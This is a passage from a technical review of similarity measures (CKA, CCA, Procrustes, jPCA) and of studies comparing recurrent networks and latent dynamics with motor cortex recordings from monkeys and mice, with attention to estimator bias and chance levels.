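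*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) shows how this could mislead researchers who compare networks with brains. The team compared the layers of two image-recognition networks with two kinds of brain data. One was functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue, from three people who saw 720 classes of objects. The other was magnetoencephalography, which picks up magnetic fields outside the head, from three people who saw 1,854 classes. Shuffling the images lowered ordinary CKA only slightly for the MRI data and did not lower it for the magnetic recordings. A reader who saw only the unshuffled scores would have concluded that both networks resembled the brain.

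They use an existing correction that leaves out the diagonal and adjusts the centring to match. The corrected score can be negative and averages about zero for unrelated data. In their tests it was near zero for random and shuffled data and slightly positive for the correctly ordered MRI data. It also recovered a known pattern, in which early visual areas best match early network layers and later areas match later layers. The magnetic recordings showed no alignment, but this may be due to noise in the recordings and the team's preprocessing rather than a real difference between networks and brains.

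Procrustes distance can also come out too small when there are few stimuli, because the rotation $Q$ has many free parameters and can fit chance patterns. Pospisil and colleagues prove that, for $N$ units and $n$ stimuli, the error of the usual estimate shrinks at least as fast as $N/\sqrt{n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also construct a case in which it shrinks only as $\sqrt{N/n}$, so halving the error can take four times as many stimuli. Their formula for this case implies that two unrelated populations of 100 units each would have an estimated Procrustes cosine of about 0.27 with 1,000 stimuli, when the true value is 0.

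The problem is that sampling noise inflates the sum of singular values $\|C_{xy}\|_*$, but sums of even powers of the singular values have unbiased estimates. Pospisil and colleagues approximate $\|C_{xy}\|_*$ by a weighted combination of these sums, choosing the weights to balance bias against variance. The user can cap the bias by accepting a noisier estimate. In simulations and on neural data, the new estimator had much less bias than the standard one. For noisy recordings, they estimate each covariance from two separate repeats of the same stimuli, so that trial noise averages out.

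### Too few neurons

Recording too few neurons makes CKA too low, as it does for the CCA-based score that Kang and colleagues studied. The correction that Murphy and colleagues recommend does not fix this. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, derive the size of the error. If the two full populations have participation ratios $\gamma_x$ and $\gamma_y$, and the samples contain $p$ and $q$ units of equal variance, the score with the stimulus correction is on average about

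$$\frac{\mathrm{CKA}}{\sqrt{\left(1 + \frac{\gamma_x - 1}{p}\right)\left(1 + \frac{\gamma_y - 1}{q}\right)}}.$$

When 200 neurons are recorded from each of two perfectly aligned populations that both have a participation ratio of 300, the expected CKA score is 0.40 instead of 1. The error comes from the denominator, which compares each population with itself. The same sampled neurons appear on both sides, so their peculiarities match and inflate the denominator. The numerator compares two independent samples, so their peculiarities average out.

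Murphy and colleagues' corrected scores were zero on random data for any number of units, and they took this as a sign that the correction removed the dependence on the number of units. Chun and colleagues point out that it does so only when the true CKA is zero, because the error multiplies the true value. Their estimator also leaves out each neuron's product with itself when comparing a population with itself. A small bias remains because the score is a ratio of estimates.

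The team tested the new CKA estimator on recordings from about 1,000 electrodes in each of two monkeys that viewed natural images. The electrodes covered three stages of visual processing, which were V1, the first visual area of the cortex; V4, an intermediate area; and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), where many neurons respond to whole objects. For two separate sets of electrodes in the same area of the same animal, the true CKA should be 1 on average. The new estimator came close to 1 even with few electrodes, while the older ones fell well short and depended strongly on the number of electrodes. For comparisons between the two monkeys, the new estimator gave a CKA of about 0.6 for V1, 0.45 for V4 and 0.3 for IT. When the team compared the monkeys with artificial networks, the older estimators did well for V1, but their estimates for V4 and IT had not levelled off even with all available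 electrodes.

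## A network trained to produce the muscle activity of reaching monkeys

*A neural network that finds a naturalistic solution* (Sussillo, Churchland and colleagues, 2015) used CCA to compare recurrent networks with the motor cortex of two reaching monkeys. Motor cortex is the part of the brain's surface that sends movement commands towards the spinal cord. The researchers trained the networks only to reproduce the activity of the monkeys' arm muscles. Some of the networks also came to resemble the recorded neurons, but only when training favoured simple solutions.

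Researchers have long disagreed about what motor cortex does during a reach. Its neurons have complicated firing patterns, with rates that often rise and fall more than once. On the representational view, each neuron's firing encodes features of the movement, such as the direction or velocity of the hand. On the dynamical view, motor cortex is a pattern generator, in which the activity at each moment drives the activity that follows, and the muscles receive weighted sums of this activity. A pattern generator needs some activity that resembles neither muscle activity nor hand movement. For example, a simple oscillator that produces a sine wave must also contain a cosine wave, even if only the sine reaches the output.

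### The reaches and the networks

Each trial began with the monkey touching a spot at the centre of a screen. A target appeared, sometimes with barriers around it, and the monkey had to wait for a go cue before reaching. Each of the 27 arrangements of targets and barriers required a different reach, some straight and some curved, and the monkeys made each reach about 20 to 50 times. The team recorded 161 units in monkey J and 307 in monkey N from primary motor cortex and the neighbouring dorsal premotor cortex, and pooled the two areas for the main analyses. Electrodes in the arm and shoulder recorded the activity of seven muscles in monkey J and eight in monkey N.

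While a monkey waits for the go cue, many of these neurons fire at a steady rate that depends on the upcoming reach. This is called preparatory activity. About 150 ms before the hand moves, their firing starts to change rapidly. The muscles stay almost inactive until just before the movement.

Each network had 300 units, which followed the equations

$$\tau\frac{dx_i}{dt} = -x_i + \sum_k J_{ik}\,r_k + \sum_k B_{ik}\,u_k + b_i, \qquad z_m = \sum_k W_{mk}\,r_k + c_m.$$

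Here $x_i$ is the state of unit $i$, and its firing rate $r_i$ is a nonlinear function of that state. $J$ is the matrix of recurrent weights, $u$ represents the inputs, and $z$ represents the outputs, one per muscle recording. The time constant $\tau$ was 50 ms, so the state of a unit with no input would decay to about a third of its starting value in that time.

The network had seven inputs. One was a hold signal, which was the same for every reach and whose end was the cue to move. The other six stayed constant during preparation and specified which reach to make. The team derived these six values from the monkeys' neural recordings by averaging the preparatory activity for each reach and keeping the first six principal components. These components captured 81% of the variance in preparatory activity for monkey J and 72% for monkey N. When preparation ended, all seven inputs switched off,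 and the network had to generate the muscle activity from the state it was in.

Real reaches also involve feedback from the eyes and the arm, which the main networks lacked. Sussillo and colleagues argued that feedback could not explain the earliest part of the response, because neural activity starts to change about 150 ms before the hand moves, and signals from the moving arm take at least another 25 ms to affect the cortex. In additional simulations, networks that received a filtered copy of their own output as feedback developed the same basic solution.

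The researchers trained unregularized networks to minimise only the error in muscle activity, and regularized networks to also minimise penalties on large input and output weights, high firing rates, and complicated dynamics. The penalty on complicated dynamics makes any disturbance die away as fast as it would in a single isolated unit, unless the task requires it to last longer. Both kinds of network learned the task equally well, with a normalized error of 7% for monkey J and 3% for monkey N, so the muscle activity alone is no basis for preferring either as a model of the brain.

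The unregularized networks also began with much larger random recurrent weights, which make a network's activity chaotic before training. The main comparison therefore varies the starting weights and the penalties together. It uses only one network of each kind per monkey, so it does not show how much the scores would vary between networks trained the same way.

### The canonical correlations

To compare a network with the recordings, the team reduced each response matrix to ten principal components. They then ran CCA on the period from 400 ms before to 400 ms after movement onset, across all 27 reaches, and averaged the ten canonical correlations. The results for monkey J are below.

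| Model | Mean of ten canonical correlations |
|---|---|
| Regularized network | 0.74 |
| Complex kinematic model | 0.59 |
| Velocity model | 0.58 |
| Unregularized network | 0.51 |
| Untrained network | 0.49 |

Sussillo and colleagues give the last four values without labels, so this report matches them to the models in the order listed in their figure caption. Results from a second set of networks, in which the untrained network scored 0.50 and the unregularized one 0.53, support this matching.

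The velocity and complex kinematic models are representational. Units in the velocity model respond to the reach's endpoint and peak speed during preparation, and to the hand's horizontal velocity, vertical velocity and speed during the movement. Units in the complex kinematic model also respond to position, acceleration and jerk (the rate of change of acceleration). The untrained network received the same inputs as the trained ones.

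All five models had at least one very high canonical correlation because they all switch from a steady preparatory state to changing activity at about the same time. They differed in how quickly the later correlations fell. Averaging over ten correlations puts the velocity model at a disadvantage. It is built from six quantities, so if its tuning is linear, it has only six dimensions apart from noise and can match at most six of the ten. But the complex kinematic model uses more quantities and scored only 0.01 higher, so having too few dimensions is probably not the main reason both models fall short.

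How much of the 0.74 correlation could arise by chance depends on the number of independent samples. As a rule of thumb, a signal with no frequencies above $B$ carries about $2BT$ independent values in a time $T$. If most of the activity stays below 2.5 cycles per second, an 800 ms reach gives about four values, and 27 reaches give roughly 100. With that many samples and ten dimensions on each side, the large-sample theory for independent noise predicts a mean canonical correlation of about 0.27. The untrained network reaches 0.49, well above this level, so its correlation must come largely from the shared inputs and timing. This makes it a more demanding baseline than noise, and the regularized network's correlation is 0.25 higher.

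The unregularized network scores only 0.02 higher than it, despite producing the muscle activity as accurately as the regularized network. Learning the task by itself therefore added almost nothing to the resemblance.

The second set of networks is stronger evidence for this point because it removes the difference in starting weights. The team started a network with large random weights and applied the penalties throughout training, saving copies along the way. The error in muscle activity fell quickly, then rose very slightly over the second half of training. The mean canonical correlation kept climbing during that time, from 0.50 at the start to 0.67 at the end. Training without penalties raised it only to 0.53. Since performance was no longer improving, the later part of the increase came from the penalties, which were still simplifying the network's dynamics.

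The regularized network's simpler dynamics also made it more robust. When the researchers added random errors to the preparatory inputs or the recurrent weights, its muscle activity changed much less than the unregularized network's. Brains also have noisy neurons and unreliable synapses, so evolution or learning may favour simple dynamics for the same reason.

The penalty on firing rates and the nonlinear function that converts a unit's state into its rate can each affect how closely a network resembles motor cortex. Among 100-unit networks that learned delayed reaches to eight targets, those with a smooth, saturating function (the hyperbolic tangent) showed little preparatory activity when the rate penalty was small. A larger penalty made their preparatory activity more like that of motor cortex. With a rectified linear function, which leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative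 ones to zero, the population showed little preparatory activity at any penalty across four orders of magnitude. Some individual units in those networks still had strong preparatory activity, so a few well-chosen examples could have suggested a match that the population lacked.

### Rotations in the population

A second comparison used a method called jPCA, which Churchland and co-workers had introduced in 2012 to look for rotations in neural activity. If two patterns of activity rise and fall with one lagging the other by a quarter of a cycle, plotting them against each other gives a circle. The method fits the activity with the equation

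$$\frac{dx}{dt} = Mx, \qquad M^T = -M,$$

where $x$ is now the state of the whole population, reduced to its first 12 principal components. The condition on $M$ permits only rotations. The squared distance of the state from the origin changes at the rate $2x^TMx$, which is zero for any such matrix, so the state can circle the origin but never approach it or move away. The eigenvalues of $M$ come in pairs $\pm i\omega$. Each pair defines a plane in which the state turns $\omega/2\pi$ times per second.

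Sussillo and colleagues applied the method to the half second from 280 ms before movement onset to 220 ms after it, again for monkey J.

| | Recorded neurons | Regularized network | Unregularized network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit of a pure rotation ($R^2$) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Frequencies in the top three planes (cycles per second) | 2.1, 1.3, 0.9 | 2.4, 1.6, 0.9 | 1.3, 0.8, 0.6 |
| Variance within those planes | 45% | 50% | 41% |

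The rotations in the regularized network match those in the neurons in strength and speed, while the rotations in the unregularized network are weaker and about half as fast. The muscle recordings have no such rotations, so the network did not simply copy them from its training target. The recorded neurons also have higher canonical correlations with the regularized network than with the muscle activity.

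### Fixed points

Since every weight in an artificial network is known, researchers can also work out how it produces its output. A fixed point is a state in which the network would remain if nothing disturbed it. The team searched numerically for states at which all the derivatives $dx_i/dt$ are zero. Near such a state $x^*$, a small deviation $\delta$ approximately follows a linear equation,

$$\frac{d\delta}{dt} = A\,\delta, \qquad A = \frac{1}{\tau}\big(-I + J\,\mathrm{diag}(r'(x^*))\big),$$

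where $r'$ is the slope of the function from state to rate. The eigenvalues of $A$ describe the modes, the basic patterns in which a deviation can evolve. A pair of eigenvalues $-1/T \pm i\omega$ gives a pattern that decays with time constant $T$ while it rotates at $\omega/2\pi$ cycles per second. With a time constant of 200 ms and a frequency of 2 cycles per second, for instance, it would shrink to 8% of its size over one full turn.

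During the movement, the regularized network had a single fixed point for all 27 reaches. A few networks with other random starting weights had two or three fixed points close together. Almost all of the regularized network's modes decayed quickly. Of the few that decayed slowly, at least three were strongly oscillatory, with time constants of roughly 100 to 400 ms and frequencies of about 0.5 to 2.5 cycles per second.

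The preparatory inputs hold the network in a different state for each reach, far from the fixed point. When the inputs end, the state moves towards the fixed point and rotates around it. The starting state sets the amplitude and phase of the rotation. The output weights turn these rotations into muscle activity. The unregularized network had a very large number of approximate fixed points and no comparably simple mechanism.

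The analysis also provides a check on jPCA, which uses only the activity. For the regularized network, the three frequencies from jPCA agreed closely with the three highest among the lasting modes. Two of the three jPCA planes overlapped heavily with planes calculated from the weights, and the third overlapped less. So jPCA recovers much of the mechanism in at least one system where the mechanism is known. No one can repeat this check on the monkeys, because their neurons' connections are unknown.

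Some of the agreement between network and brain is to be expected. The third penalty suppresses the recurrent part of $A$, so it was bound to leave few lasting modes. No penalty specified their frequencies, but near the fixed point each output is approximately a sum of modes, so the modes have to contain the frequencies of the muscle activity. If motor cortex drives the muscles through simple dynamics, it is under the same constraint. The match is therefore good evidence that simple dynamics can produce the muscle activity with responses that resemble those of motor cortex, but weaker evidence about how the neurons are connected.

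### What the inputs could explain

The six inputs that specify the reach came from the same neurons that the researchers later compared with the network. This could raise the score even if the two systems generate movement in different ways. The CCA window starts 400 ms before movement onset and the preparatory plateau lasts until about 150 ms before it, so nearly a third of the window is preparatory activity. Throughout that time, the network receives inputs that capture most of the variance in the neurons' preparatory activity.

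The problem could be serious because preparation and movement use nearly separate dimensions of motor cortex activity. *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* (Kao, Sadabadi and Hennequin, 2021) reports that the principal components of preparatory activity account for little of the variance during movement. CCA can therefore weight the neurons so that their weighted sum reflects almost only preparation. If the network separates the two periods in a similar way, some of the ten canonical correlations may mostly measure how well it retains its inputs.

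The untrained and unregularized networks are controls for the effect of the inputs. Both received the same inputs as the regularized network and scored about 0.5, so the inputs alone do not produce 0.74. But neither control transmits the inputs as clearly as the regularized network does. The untrained network had large random weights, and its chaotic activity would partly hide the inputs, whereas simpler dynamics would interfere with them less. The rise from 0.50 to 0.67 during training is open to the same objection, because the penalties may have made the inputs more visible in the network's activity by simplifying its dynamics.

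A stricter control would keep the inputs and the penalties but train the network on muscle activity assigned to the wrong reaches. If the network still scored close to 0.74, most of the resemblance would come from the inputs and from simplicity in general. Restricting CCA to the movement period would also help, although the inputs could still influence the result because they set the state from which the movement activity starts.

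Some later work suggests that a good match does not require neural inputs. Kao and colleagues started each reach from a state optimised to produce the right forces at the joints of a model arm, without using recordings. They still found a high average canonical correlation with the recordings from monkeys J and N, which makes it less likely that the neural inputs explain the 2015 result. They built three kinds of network that differed in the strength and arrangement of their recurrent connections. All three resembled motor cortex to a similar degree during movement, so the researchers could not use this comparison to distinguish the three designs.

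### Other explanations of the rotations

Representational models can also produce clear rotations if their neurons respond to the hand's movement with different delays. The representational models that Churchland and co-workers tested in 2012 rotated only weakly, which seems to favour the dynamical view, but those models gave every neuron the same delay. Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016), in *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, pointed out that real delays vary widely between neurons. They simulated 200 neurons tuned to velocity in a centre-out task, where an animal reaches from a central point to one of several targets around it. When they gave the neurons delays with a standard deviation of 72 ms, jPCA found clear rotations.

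Delays can have this effect because they add new shapes to the population's activity. If a neuron's response is a bump $f(t)$, a copy delayed by a small time $d$ is approximately $f(t) - d\,f'(t)$. A population whose neurons have different delays therefore contains both the bump and its slope, and plotting one against the other traces a loop. The loop appears even though each neuron only follows the hand at its own delay and nothing in the population generates a pattern.

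To separate the two explanations, Michaels and colleagues devised a permutation test. They shuffled each neuron's responses among the reaches independently, so that its response to a leftward reach might become its response to an upward one. They kept only shuffles that left the covariances between neurons at least 95% similar to the originals. Shuffling changes which responses occur together in a given reach but preserves every neuron's delay, so rotations that come from delays should survive. It should disrupt rotations that come from a generator, because each reach sets one amplitude and phase for the whole population.

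The simulations behaved this way. Rotations in the velocity model were no stronger than in its reassigned versions ($p = 0.71$), whereas those in a simulated generator were far stronger ($p < 0.001$). The motor cortex recordings gave the same result as the generator, as did a recurrent network that received only the target's position and a hold signal. The network's result is further evidence that the rotations do not depend on inputs taken from neurons. A more elaborate tuning model with delays came closer to the conventional threshold of 0.05 ($p = 0.09$). Michaels and colleagues also warn that the analysis is unreliable with few neurons or few reaches.

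The study weakens one comparison in the 2015 paper. Sussillo and colleagues used two representational models from the 2012 work that did not include variable delays. Delays would give the models more dimensions and might raise their scores of 0.58 and 0.59.

The permutation test counts against tuning with delays, but it does not show where the pattern comes from. Kalidindi, Cross and colleagues (2021) trained networks to control a model arm with two joints and six muscles in *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*. The networks received delayed signals about the arm's position, velocity and muscle activity. In one task, they had to hold the arm still against unexpected pushes. A pure rotation explained 55% of the change in activity in the network's output layer, compared with a median of 27% in artificial data with matching covariances. The signals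 from the arm also rotated, but the muscle activity did not.

The team then trained a version in which all the recurrent connections stayed at zero, and it still had rotations. This network could not generate a pattern internally, but its output moved the arm, and the arm's movement changed its input. Monkeys doing similar tasks also had rotations in somatosensory cortex (which processes touch and limb position) and parietal cortex, as well as in motor cortex. Rotations in motor cortex therefore do not show that connections within motor cortex produce them.

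This result contradicts a common reading of the 2015 study more than the study itself. Sussillo and colleagues describe their networks as models of dynamics rather than of cortical wiring, and they leave open whether the circuit that produces the dynamics lies within motor cortex, spans several brain areas, or includes sensory feedback. A network driven by feedback from the arm is still part of a dynamical system, but the state of that system includes the state of the arm.

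CCA scores also do not establish whether motor cortex generates its activity through recurrent connections or receives the pattern from outside. In *Interplay between external inputs and recurrent dynamics during movement preparation and execution*, Bachschmid-Romano, Hatsopoulos and Brunel (2023) fitted a model of motor cortex to recordings from a centre-out task. They could reproduce the data either with strong recurrent connections or with external inputs that supplied the pattern and no direction-specific recurrent connections. During movement, the mean canonical correlation with the recordings was 0.82 for the recurrent version and 0.74 for the externally driven one. The researchers describe the dynamics of the two as almost indistinguishable. They preferred strong recurrent connections mainly because they assumed that large inputs from other areas would require more energy.

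### How the recipe has changed

The version without direction-specific recurrence thus has the same score as the regularized network from 2015. The match is a coincidence, since the two scores come from different methods. Studies of motor cortex have used CCA with different numbers of components, time windows and averages.

| Study | Components kept | Period compared | Correlations reported | Mean expected from noise with 100 samples |
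|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sussillo and colleagues | 10 for neurons, 10 for network | 400 ms either side of movement onset | All 10 | 0.27 |
| Kao and colleagues | 21 for each monkey, 14 for network | 400 ms either side of movement onset | All 14 | 0.42 |
| Bachschmid-Romano and colleagues | Enough for 90% of the variance | Preparation and movement separately | All | Depends on the number kept |
| Zhang and colleagues | 30 for neurons, 30 for network | Different periods for neurons and network | First 10 | 0.78 |

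The study in the last row is *Neural geometry from mixed sensorimotor selectivity for predictive sensorimotor control* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Monkeys intercepted targets that moved around a circle, and artificial networks learned to do the same task.

The last column uses the same large-sample theory as before and assumes 100 independent samples for every recipe. It shows how strongly the recipe alone can affect the mean, but it does not estimate the chance level in each study, because the numbers of samples differ. If 30 components were kept and the best ten reported, pure noise would have a higher average than the regularized network's 0.74.

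The number of reaches also matters. The networks of Kao and colleagues made eight straight reaches, whereas Sussillo and colleagues used 27 varied ones. By the earlier rule of thumb, eight reaches of 800 ms provide about 32 independent samples, fewer than the 35 dimensions of the two datasets combined. With so few samples, some of the canonical correlations could be close to 1 for any two sets of equally smooth signals. The true number of samples is probably higher, because the weaker components change faster than 2.5 cycles per second. Kao and colleagues also obtained similar results with other numbers of components, but this does not replace a test against mismatched reaches.

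Researchers must also choose how to align the two sets of activity in time. In Kao and colleagues' networks, activity starts to change as soon as the movement begins, whereas in the monkeys it changes about 100 ms earlier. The team therefore set the network's movement onset 100 ms later before comparing the two. Zhang and colleagues divided two seconds of neural activity and 320 ms of network activity into 40 bins each, so each row of their tables pairs 50 ms of recording with 8 ms of network activity. A high correlation shows that the two go through similar shapes in the same order, but not that they do so at the same speed. They also computed a Procrustes measure, but on the same mismatched bins.

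The average correlation also depends on how researchers choose the number of components. Unlike a fixed number, a rule based on variance keeps more components when activity is complex or noisy, and the extra ones usually correlate less well, which lowers the average. The time window also affects the correlations. In the 2015 study, the shift from preparation to movement gave every model at least one high correlation. Scoring movement separately, as was done for the 2023 model, removes that shift.

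These averages therefore cannot be used to rank networks from different studies. A fair ranking would require the same steps, recordings and reaches for every network. It would also need a standard for a good score, such as the canonical correlations between neural recordings from two monkeys making the same movements.

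## Aligning motor cortex activity across days and animals

The canonical correlations between recordings from two monkeys making the same reaches give a baseline for judging a network. The monkeys have different neurons, and an electrode array samples at most a few hundred of them, but both brains solve the task as monkeys do. A network whose correlations with a monkey's recordings fall well below this baseline differs from that monkey's motor cortex more than another monkey's motor cortex does.

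The two main studies of this kind compare latent dynamics, the time courses of the few activity patterns that carry most of a population's variance. The researchers run PCA on each recording session separately, then use CCA to match the components of two sessions, a step they call alignment.

### One monkey on different days

Gallego, Perich and colleagues (2020), in *Long-term stability of cortical population dynamics underlying consistent behavior*, first compared recordings from the same monkey on different days. Six monkeys made centre-out reaches, most of them to eight targets, over periods from three weeks to about two years. Electrode arrays recorded from primary motor cortex, dorsal premotor cortex or a part of somatosensory cortex that tracks the position of the arm. Over weeks, an array loses some neurons and picks up others, so the firing rates and preferred directions on its channels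 drift. The monkeys' movements changed much less. Hand velocities on different days had a mean correlation above 0.77 in every monkey.

For primary motor cortex, the team kept ten principal components per day, paired single trials that had the same target, and averaged the top four canonical correlations. They divided this average by the same average computed between two halves of a single day's trials. In one monkey the ratio was 0.93, so different days matched almost as well as two halves of the same day. The other motor cortex implants gave similar results, including one they followed for two years.

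Before alignment, the ratio was 0.38. This value comes from correlating each principal component from one day with the same-numbered component from the other, so it is not a chance level for CCA. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, and the order of the components depends on which neurons the array records, so two recordings of identical dynamics could score poorly before alignment.

The aligned signals also carried information about the movement. A linear decoder trained to predict hand velocity from one day's latent dynamics did nearly as well on another day's aligned dynamics, even across two years, whereas decoders that used the recorded channels got worse. In premotor cortex, classifiers predicted which of the eight targets a monkey was about to reach for. In one example, a classifier trained on the same day was right 73% of the time. A classifier trained on another day was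 right 54% of the time with alignment and 23% with the recorded channels, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Over all pairs of days, the aligned classifiers came closer to the same-day ones than in this example. But alignment pairs trials by target, so it already uses the later day's target labels, which could make these predictions look better than they are.

Gallego and colleagues tested whether CCA is so flexible that it makes unstable dynamics look stable. They multiplied each trial's latent dynamics by a cosine wave that completed one cycle per trial, which kept the signals smooth and left the trials clustered by target. The canonical correlations fell, so CCA cannot undo every smooth change. This test is lenient because the cosine reverses the sign of every signal in the middle of the reach, and a subtler change might not lower the correlations. CCA also cannot detect any invertible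 linear change. The researchers concede that they cannot rule out such a change in the brain, so their result shows that the dynamics are stable up to a linear map.

### Three monkeys and 126 comparisons

Safaie, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour*, applied the same steps to pairs of monkeys. They used 21 centre-out sessions (12 from monkey C, six from monkey M and three from monkey J), which gave 126 pairs of sessions from different animals. The arrays recorded an average of 63 units in monkey J and 277 in one of monkey C's hemispheres. Ten principal components accounted for about 60% of the variance. The team compared single trials, 15 to each of eight targets, from 50 ms before movement onset to 400 ms after.

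The correlations between monkeys were nearly as high as those within one monkey. For the within-monkey reference, Safaie and colleagues drew two random subsets of trials from one session, ran CCA, repeated this 1,000 times and took the 99th percentile. This reference is more demanding than the average that Gallego and colleagues used.

Safaie and colleagues summarise each pair of sessions by the mean of the top four canonical correlations. They plot these means without giving the numerical values, and the axis in their 2022 preprint is marked from 0.6 to 0.8. These means are not directly comparable with the 0.74 that the regularized network scored against monkey J of the 2015 study, because that figure averages all ten correlations. Averaging only the top four gives a higher value even for unrelated data, where the noise level rises from 0.27 for all ten correlations to about 0.44. The monkeys'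 mean over all ten would also be lower than their mean over the top four.

The team used two lower-bound controls. The first shuffled the targets between sessions and took a 450 ms window from a random point in each trial or the pause between trials. The second, called tensor maximum entropy, generated random surrogate data that kept the covariances of the real recordings across time, neurons or conditions. Both controls scored well below the real pairs.

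The researchers tested whether the shared signals were related to movement by training a recurrent decoder on one monkey's latent dynamics and using it to predict another monkey's hand position. In an example from the preprint, the squared correlation between predicted and actual positions was 0.86 across monkeys after alignment, 0.02 across monkeys without alignment, and 0.84 when the decoder was trained and tested on the same monkey. Over all 126 pairs, decoding across monkeys was nearly as accurate as decoding within one, although the difference was statistically significant ($p = 3.1 \times 10^{-6}$). Accuracy hardly changed when the team used separate trials for alignment, decoder training and testing. This is good evidence against overfitting, because chance matches that CCA found in one set of trials would not help predict movements in another.

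### Mice, the striatum and planning

Four mice reached for and pulled a joystick placed in one of two positions less than a centimetre apart. Six sessions gave 13 comparisons between mice. The mice's motor cortex activity aligned less well than the monkeys', and decoders transferred less accurately from one mouse to another. Safaie and colleagues attribute this to the mice's more variable reaches. Across both species, pairs of sessions with more similar movements had higher canonical correlations. But the mice also differed from the monkeys in task, number of targets and type of electrode, so comparing the two species does not isolate the effect of behaviour.

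In the same mice, the team recorded from the dorsolateral striatum, a structure beneath the cortex that does not connect directly to the spinal cord. The correlations between mice were as high there as in motor cortex, and decoding worked equally well. The match between animals therefore extends beyond the area that sends commands to the spinal cord.

The planning analysis used 72 comparisons between monkeys C and M. Correlations were about as high before the movement as during it, and a classifier trained on one monkey predicted the other's intended target nearly as well as a classifier trained on that other monkey. Safaie and colleagues argue that feedback from the moving arm cannot explain this match, because the brain generates planning activity internally. This argument is only partly convincing, because their planning window runs from 400 ms before movement onset to 50 ms after it,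 and motor cortex activity starts to change about 150 ms before the hand moves. Almost half the window therefore covers the transition into movement. The target also stayed on the screen during the delay, according to Gallego and colleagues, so both monkeys were looking at matching pictures.

### Networks that learned to be different

If similar reaches always produced similar latent dynamics, a high score between two monkeys would follow from their behaviour alone. Safaie and colleagues tested whether they do, using recurrent networks of 300 units. Each network received a hold signal, which dropped to zero at the go cue, and two numbers giving the target's direction. Its two outputs had to reproduce the hand positions from the monkeys' recorded reaches.

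Ten standard networks, which started from different random weights, trained only to reduce the squared error in hand position, $L$. Ten constrained networks learned the same task with an added penalty for resembling a standard network that had already finished training:

$$L_{\text{constrained}} = L + \alpha\sum_{i=1}^{4}c_i^2.$$

Here $c_1$ to $c_4$ are the top four canonical correlations between the two networks' latent dynamics during the movement, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The team tried $\alpha$ values of 0, 0.05, 0.25 and 0.5. At the highest value, four correlations of 0.9 would add 1.6 to the loss, eight times the threshold of 0.2 at which training could stop. A constrained network could therefore achieve a low loss only by producing the reaches in a different way.

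The constrained networks produced similar movements with different latent dynamics. They reached about as accurately as the unconstrained networks, and the hand paths of the two kinds correlated strongly, but the canonical correlations between their latent dynamics fell as $\alpha$ rose. The recurrent weights of the constrained networks also changed more during training, and the changes spread over more dimensions.

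Similar behaviour therefore does not guarantee a high score. The unregularized networks of 2015 also suggested this, and studies of thousands of trained networks have found that one task can have many solutions. But the penalty acts directly on the canonical correlations, so the experiment shows that dissimilar solutions exist, not that a learning brain would be likely to find one. The standard networks shared a task, a design and a learning rule but no evolutionary history, and they aligned better with one another than the constrained networks did.

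### Shared circuits or shared behaviour

Safaie and colleagues consider two hypotheses. The first is that each brain learns its own latent dynamics during development, so two individuals may develop different dynamics. The second is that the genome specifies enough of the circuit's organisation to lead every member of a species to similar dynamics. They conclude that their results support the second.

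Several other things could raise the scores, and the two studies have a control for most of them.

| Possible source of a high score | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CCA aligns any two recordings | Random windows with shuffled targets | Much lower correlations |
| Smooth signals | Surrogate data with matching covariances | Lower correlations |
| CCA's freedom to stretch the data | Procrustes rotation instead of CCA | Similar correlations |
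| The layout of the eight targets | Alignment on each trial's average activity | Much lower correlations |
| Few, repeated conditions | Reaches between random targets | Still close to the within-monkey level |
| Neurons that each follow the hand | Simulated neurons tuned to direction and speed | Lower correlations |
| Similar behaviour alone | Networks penalized for similarity | Similar reaches, lower correlations |

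The layout of the targets matters because both monkeys reach to the same circle of positions. As *Progressively shifting patterns of co-modulation among premotor cortex neurons* (2025) explains, the path of neural activity for a reach at 0° lies closer to the one for 45° than to the one for 180° in both brains. To test whether this shared layout was enough to produce the alignment, Safaie and colleagues averaged each neuron's activity over each trial, found the CCA weights that aligned these averages, and applied the weights to the full time courses. The correlations were much lower than with ordinary alignment. Some of this drop was inevitable, because weights chosen to match the time courses will always match them better than weights chosen to match the averages. The control shows that the layout alone does not produce the full score, but the size of the drop is a poor measure of how much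 the layout contributes.

Smoothness and repetition together are harder to rule out as a source of high correlations. By the earlier rule of thumb, eight reaches of 450 ms contain only about 18 independent values, while the two sessions have 20 dimensions combined. The average activity of two unrelated brains could therefore produce some correlations near 1, though variation between single trials would lower them. The random-window control sets the chance level too low. Its windows start at different points, so the 15 trials to a target no longer repeat one pattern, and the control data contain more independent samples than the real data. Surrogate data that keep the covariance over time make a fairer comparison because they are as smooth as the recordings.

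In the random-target task, monkeys C, M and T made sequences of four reaches to unpredictable positions. The researchers matched reaches between animals by starting point, direction and duration, which gave up to 29 conditions per pair of sessions. Correlations between monkeys stayed close to the within-monkey level, and the match held with only about 20 neurons. When the researchers shuffled the conditions so that one monkey's reaches no longer corresponded to the other's, the correlations fell. This drop is the most direct evidence that the match depends on what the monkeys were doing at the time, rather than on smoothness or a common burst of activity at movement onset.

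Gallego and colleagues gave each simulated neuron a preferred direction and a response to speed fitted to a real recording. Simulated populations from two days aligned less well with each other than the real ones did. A richer tuning model, such as one with the varied delays that Michaels and colleagues used, might reduce this difference.

None of these controls separates the effects of shared circuits from those of shared behaviour, because the animals in each comparison had both. Safaie and colleagues note that smooth, constrained movements may partly explain why so few dimensions suffice, and that limbs with similar mechanics impose their own constraints. Two brains that move similar arms along the same paths need similar commands, regardless of any genetically specified circuitry. The monkeys had also practised the centre-out task for at least several months. One of the team's comparisons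 supports the behavioural explanation. Two monkeys doing the same task had more similar latent dynamics than one monkey doing two related wrist or grasping tasks, so the task made more difference than the individual brain.

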